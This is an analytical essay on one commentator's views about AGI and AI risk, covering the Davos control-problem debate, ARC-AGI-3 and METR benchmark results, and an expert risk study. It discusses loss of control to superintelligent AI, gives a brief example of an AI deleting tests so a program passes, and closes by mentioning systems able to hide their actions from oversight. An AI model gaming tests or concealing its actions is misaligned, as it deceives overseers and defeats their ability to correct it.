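Badminton has long doubted that machines will surpass human intelligence. He worries more about people handing decisions to machines than about machines seizing control. He gives no probability of his own for either, and he expresses much of his view in asides.

### From Hawking to the Terminator

His earliest statement on the subject probably dates from 2022. It appears in an undated Gulf News interview, *Will AI be smarter than humans?*, in which the interviewer refers to 2021 as a finished year, says a 2014 warning by the physicist Stephen Hawking came "almost a decade ago", and never mentions ChatGPT.

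Hawking had said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Badminton chuckled and replied that "Hawking always loved a good joke". He called the idea of machines surpassing humanity's intelligence "overstretched", without giving a reason. But he shared Hawking's caution about the military, saying people can't outsource the decision "to hit the button and send the bomb". This worry holds even if he is right about intelligence, because a weapons system can hit the wrong target without being smarter than a person.

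His 2023 podcasts touch on the singularity, an imagined point after which AI improves itself too fast for people to follow, but they add little about his views. Danaylov lists "the 'singular' future" among the topics of their February interview, but the list doesn't give Badminton's opinion. In October, Badminton told The Futurists podcast that he had looked a few centuries ahead and considered worlds after a singularity, along with civilisations spread over several planets. He said that the further out he looks, the closer he gets to speculative fiction. Later in the transcript, somebody says AI won't suddenly reach infinite intelligence, but the speaker isn't named and may not be Badminton.

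On his reference page that November, Badminton (2023) mentioned the "ongoing debate on superintelligence" (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) and AGI, but took no side. He recommended following Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The two later argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. In May 2024 he remarked that AI's story is not all "Terminator realities", which someone who feared a disaster could also believe.

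### Harari and Tegmark at Davos

On 24 January 2026 Badminton posted 20 "takeaways" from a conversation at Davos between the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Most of the arguments are theirs, but Badminton added his own remarks, sometimes in the middle of a sentence, and he seldom says which of the two men made a point.

Their main argument, as he reports it, is that intelligence gives power. People keep animals in zoos because people are smarter, so a machine vastly better than people at all mental tasks would tend to end up in charge. The "control problem" is how to prevent this, and the speakers consider it unsolved and perhaps unsolvable, since chimpanzees could never control humans. They also warn against settling for a "nice" AI that is in charge, because people would still have lost control. They say some people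 in Silicon Valley openly talk about building humanity's successor.

The chimpanzee comparison makes loss of control plausible, but doesn't show that control is impossible. Chimpanzees didn't design humans, whereas people build AI systems, train them and can test them before release. But as Badminton has pointed out, nobody can fully explain how a model arrives at its output.

The speakers propose that governments hold AI to enforceable safety standards, as they do with drugs. They also propose that governments refuse AI legal personhood, so that an AI-run company couldn't own assets, sue or lobby without an accountable human. Badminton doesn't say whether he supports either proposal.

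He does give his opinion of the speakers. Harari "really pushes out the boundary of sense", he wrote, while Tegmark "grounds us". This is an odd contrast, because Tegmark is one of the best-known campaigners against superintelligence, the idea Badminton had called overstretched. His other asides are more revealing:

- Robots that build more robots would still depend on human intervention and on "limitless water, energy, and data".
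- Many people seem willing to let an autonomous AI be the boss.
- AI is making only "a slow plod forwards", with setbacks along the way because each model "deteriorates".

He attached the last remark to a takeaway that says the opposite, that progress has been faster than experts expected.

Two of his explanations are wrong. In Harari's metaphor of "AI immigration", the immigrants are the AI systems themselves, arriving in vast numbers, mostly from the United States and China. Badminton reports this correctly, but then says the phrase refers to the use of AI in border control and visa processing. This leaves out Harari's point that a country could admit millions of foreign decision-makers without noticing.

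He also describes Alan Turing's argument about control as the suggestion that machines can imitate human behaviour, including mistakes. That is closer to Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. The relevant prediction came in 1951, according to the Australian Computer Society article *Could AI outsmart us and wipe out humanity*. Turing thought that once machines could learn from experience, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

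### Superhuman without being "general"

In a post on 5 March 2026, Badminton endorsed the paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), in which Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth author argue that researchers should stop aiming for AGI. They propose aiming instead for superhuman adaptable intelligence, which they define as AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns something new, because a checklist of skills would never end.

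The paper argues against AGI by first questioning whether human intelligence is general. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, yet ordinary computer programs beat him easily. The paper concludes that humans only seem general because we don't notice all the things we are bad at. It adds that any system has limited resources, so one that tries to learn everything will lose to a specialist. By this reasoning, the best AI for folding proteins is unlikely to be the best one for folding laundry.

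Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected to the first step, arguing that a human brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The dispute is largely about the word "general", since both sides could accept the same facts about brains.

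The argument for specialists is stronger, but it doesn't rule out a system that is good at most things people care about. Those tasks share a lot of structure. Someone who learns to write clear instructions for a cook will also be better at writing them for a programmer.

Badminton concluded that human-level AI is "aiming too low" and asked whether we are ready to "start building tools". But the goal he endorsed is more ambitious than AGI. An AI that could learn to beat people at any human task could learn to beat them at persuasion, hacking and military planning. Dropping the term AGI wouldn't make such a system easier to control. The paper suggests that engineers combine separate specialists deliberately, but Badminton didn't argue that a set of specialists would be safer than a single mind, and he had previously dismissed the idea of machines surpassing us.

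### The test AI failed in March

On 30 March 2026 he returned to the subject, stating that "we are nowhere near AGI". As evidence, he wrote that AI platforms had "failed miserably" on ARC-AGI-3, a new test.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test, which consists of 135 small games, most of them secret, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules, and what counts as winning, by trial and error. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge is of little use. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this standard, and doesn't mean that a typical person would solve them all.

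The score for a level depends on how many moves the AI makes compared with a fairly efficient human:

score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

If the person needs 10 moves and the AI needs 100, the AI scores (10 ÷ 100)² = 0.01, or 1%. An AI that needs 20 moves scores 25%. Badminton used the first example, which comes from the paper. In practice, the foundation stops an AI at about five times the typical human number of moves, so it would stop an AI that needed 100 at around 50 and give it nothing for that level.

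At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. Badminton listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.37%, GPT-5.4 at 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25% and xAI's Grok 4.20 at zero. The April version of the paper has slightly different figures, with Opus first at 0.50%.

The gap closed in a little over five months. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, the top score was still 7.78% on 9 July and reached 30.16% later that month. OpenAI's GPT-6 scored 99.95% on 2 September, and GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November.

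These scores depend partly on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, using features its developer designed. The March scores came from conditions close to the standard setup, so scores from that setup are the fairer comparison. The newest of these are in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on this year's competition.

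| Date | Model | Standard setup | Maker's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Even on the stricter comparison, the best score rose from about 0.5% to over 80% within the year. When run in its maker's setup, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than humans.

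Badminton had also written that "you can't throw more compute at this". The scoring does penalize an AI for trying moves at random, but it counts only moves, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. On the standard setup, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning setting from low to maximum increased its score from 17.5% to 62.7% and made the whole run cheaper.

He had a stronger case when he suggested that progress might come from better memory and planning as well as from bigger models. The large difference between the two setups supports his point about memory. We can't determine from the scores whether he was right that "scaling alone" would fail, because OpenAI changed more than the size of its model.

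None of this proves that AGI has arrived. ARC Prize doesn't claim that it has, and points out that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. But Badminton treated a score near zero as strong evidence that AGI was far away, so he should treat a score near 100% as some evidence that it is closer than he thought. The score doesn't affect his practical advice to chief executives in the same post, which is to give AI limited jobs and ask whether it can do them reliably without heavy supervision.

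### Is progress a "slow plod"?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a more direct measure of how fast they are improving. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. They estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

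Progress was already fast when Badminton called it a plod. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the record rose from about five hours in January, set by Claude Opus 4.5, to about 12 hours by early March. She doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because its margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), found that METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR doesn't know exactly how long people take over each task, especially when no tester finished it. Allowing for this changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could really be 12 hours, or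 62. Such an error would shift every model equally, so it wouldn't change the estimated rate of progress.

The trend also counts against an argument in the paper Badminton endorsed in March. Goldfeder and colleagues say that errors accumulate in the output of models like ChatGPT as it gets longer. If a model had a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it would complete 100 steps only 37% of the time. But this assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. Models that write software can run it and revise it if it fails, which helps explain how they complete longer tasks.

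"Slow plod" is a better description of AI progress on tasks where nobody can easily check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. His claim that each model "deteriorates" is harder to defend, unless he meant that individual products sometimes get worse after release.

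Neither METR's measure nor ARC-AGI-3 can establish whether AGI is near. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length, and it can't necessarily do 27 hours of a nurse's or a diplomat's work. ARC-AGI-3 covers a narrow kind of game. The two measures also don't show whether people could keep control of a more capable system.

### Eighteen risks at 10%

On 4 June 2026 Badminton summarised a study of AI risks for chief executives. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland had consulted 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their views in light of what the others said, an approach known as the Delphi method.

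The experts judged 24 risks over five years. They gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carry on as they are. With affordable, realistic precautions, five stayed above 10%: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm such as the collapse of democracy. This threshold is far below human extinction, so a 10% chance of a catastrophe does not mean a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000, and Hurricane Katrina caused over $100 billion in damage.

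The researchers also warn against combining the figures, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains. Adding up 18 risks of 10% gives 180%, which is impossible. Treating them as independent gives an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, which is also wrong because the categories overlap. If criminals used a highly capable model to shut down a country's banks, that event could count under both dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. Badminton's post does not mention this warning.

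He repeats the researchers' comparison with industries such as aviation, where regulators would treat a 10% risk of catastrophe as intolerable. The comparison is fair as a statement about how much risk people should accept. But aviation regulators have decades of crash records to work from, while these figures are judgements rather than measurements, made by people who specialise in AI risk and may be more worried than other experts. The estimates are still a good reason to take precautions.

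His advice to chief executives follows from the study fairly well:

- Work out which of the 24 risks affect your business, and concentrate on those.
- Discuss AI safety as a matter of risk management, not public relations.
- Assume that the model you buy is imperfect, and add your own monitoring and human oversight.
- Start keeping records and preparing for incidents before new laws require it.
- Don't let competitors rush you into skipping safety work.

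The last point is the hardest to act on. He acknowledges in the post that a company that slows down bears the disadvantage alone while everyone shares the benefit, so advice to individual executives can't solve the problem. This is an argument for rules that bind everyone, which he expects but doesn't call for.

### Can he doubt AGI and still fear a catastrophe?

Most of the harms on the list could happen without a machine that matches people across the board. Criminals could cause $100 billion in losses by using AI to attack payment systems, and a government could use it to watch its opponents. Badminton seems to hold this view. When the Davos speakers said that primitive social media algorithms had already changed politics, he added that people often forget this.

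His position is harder to maintain for two of the risks, misalignment and dangerous capabilities. Misalignment means an AI pursues aims its makers or users didn't intend. This can happen with a limited system. For example, an AI told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. But misalignment probably couldn't kill a million people unless the system had far greater abilities or people gave it far more power. The study's dangerous capabilities include self-improvement, autonomy and persuasion, and how soon AI acquires them depends on how fast it is improving.

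Someone who thinks progress is a slow plod should expect less danger from these two risks by 2030 than someone who expects AI to keep improving quickly. Badminton repeated the experts' estimates without saying whether he thinks they are too high. He may believe that weak systems become dangerous when people trust them too much, which would fit his remarks about bombs and AI bosses.

That would also explain why his advice relies so heavily on human oversight. Oversight works well when a model makes mistakes or an employee trusts it too much. His advice to executives doesn't cover a system capable enough to hide what it was doing, where oversight would work less well.
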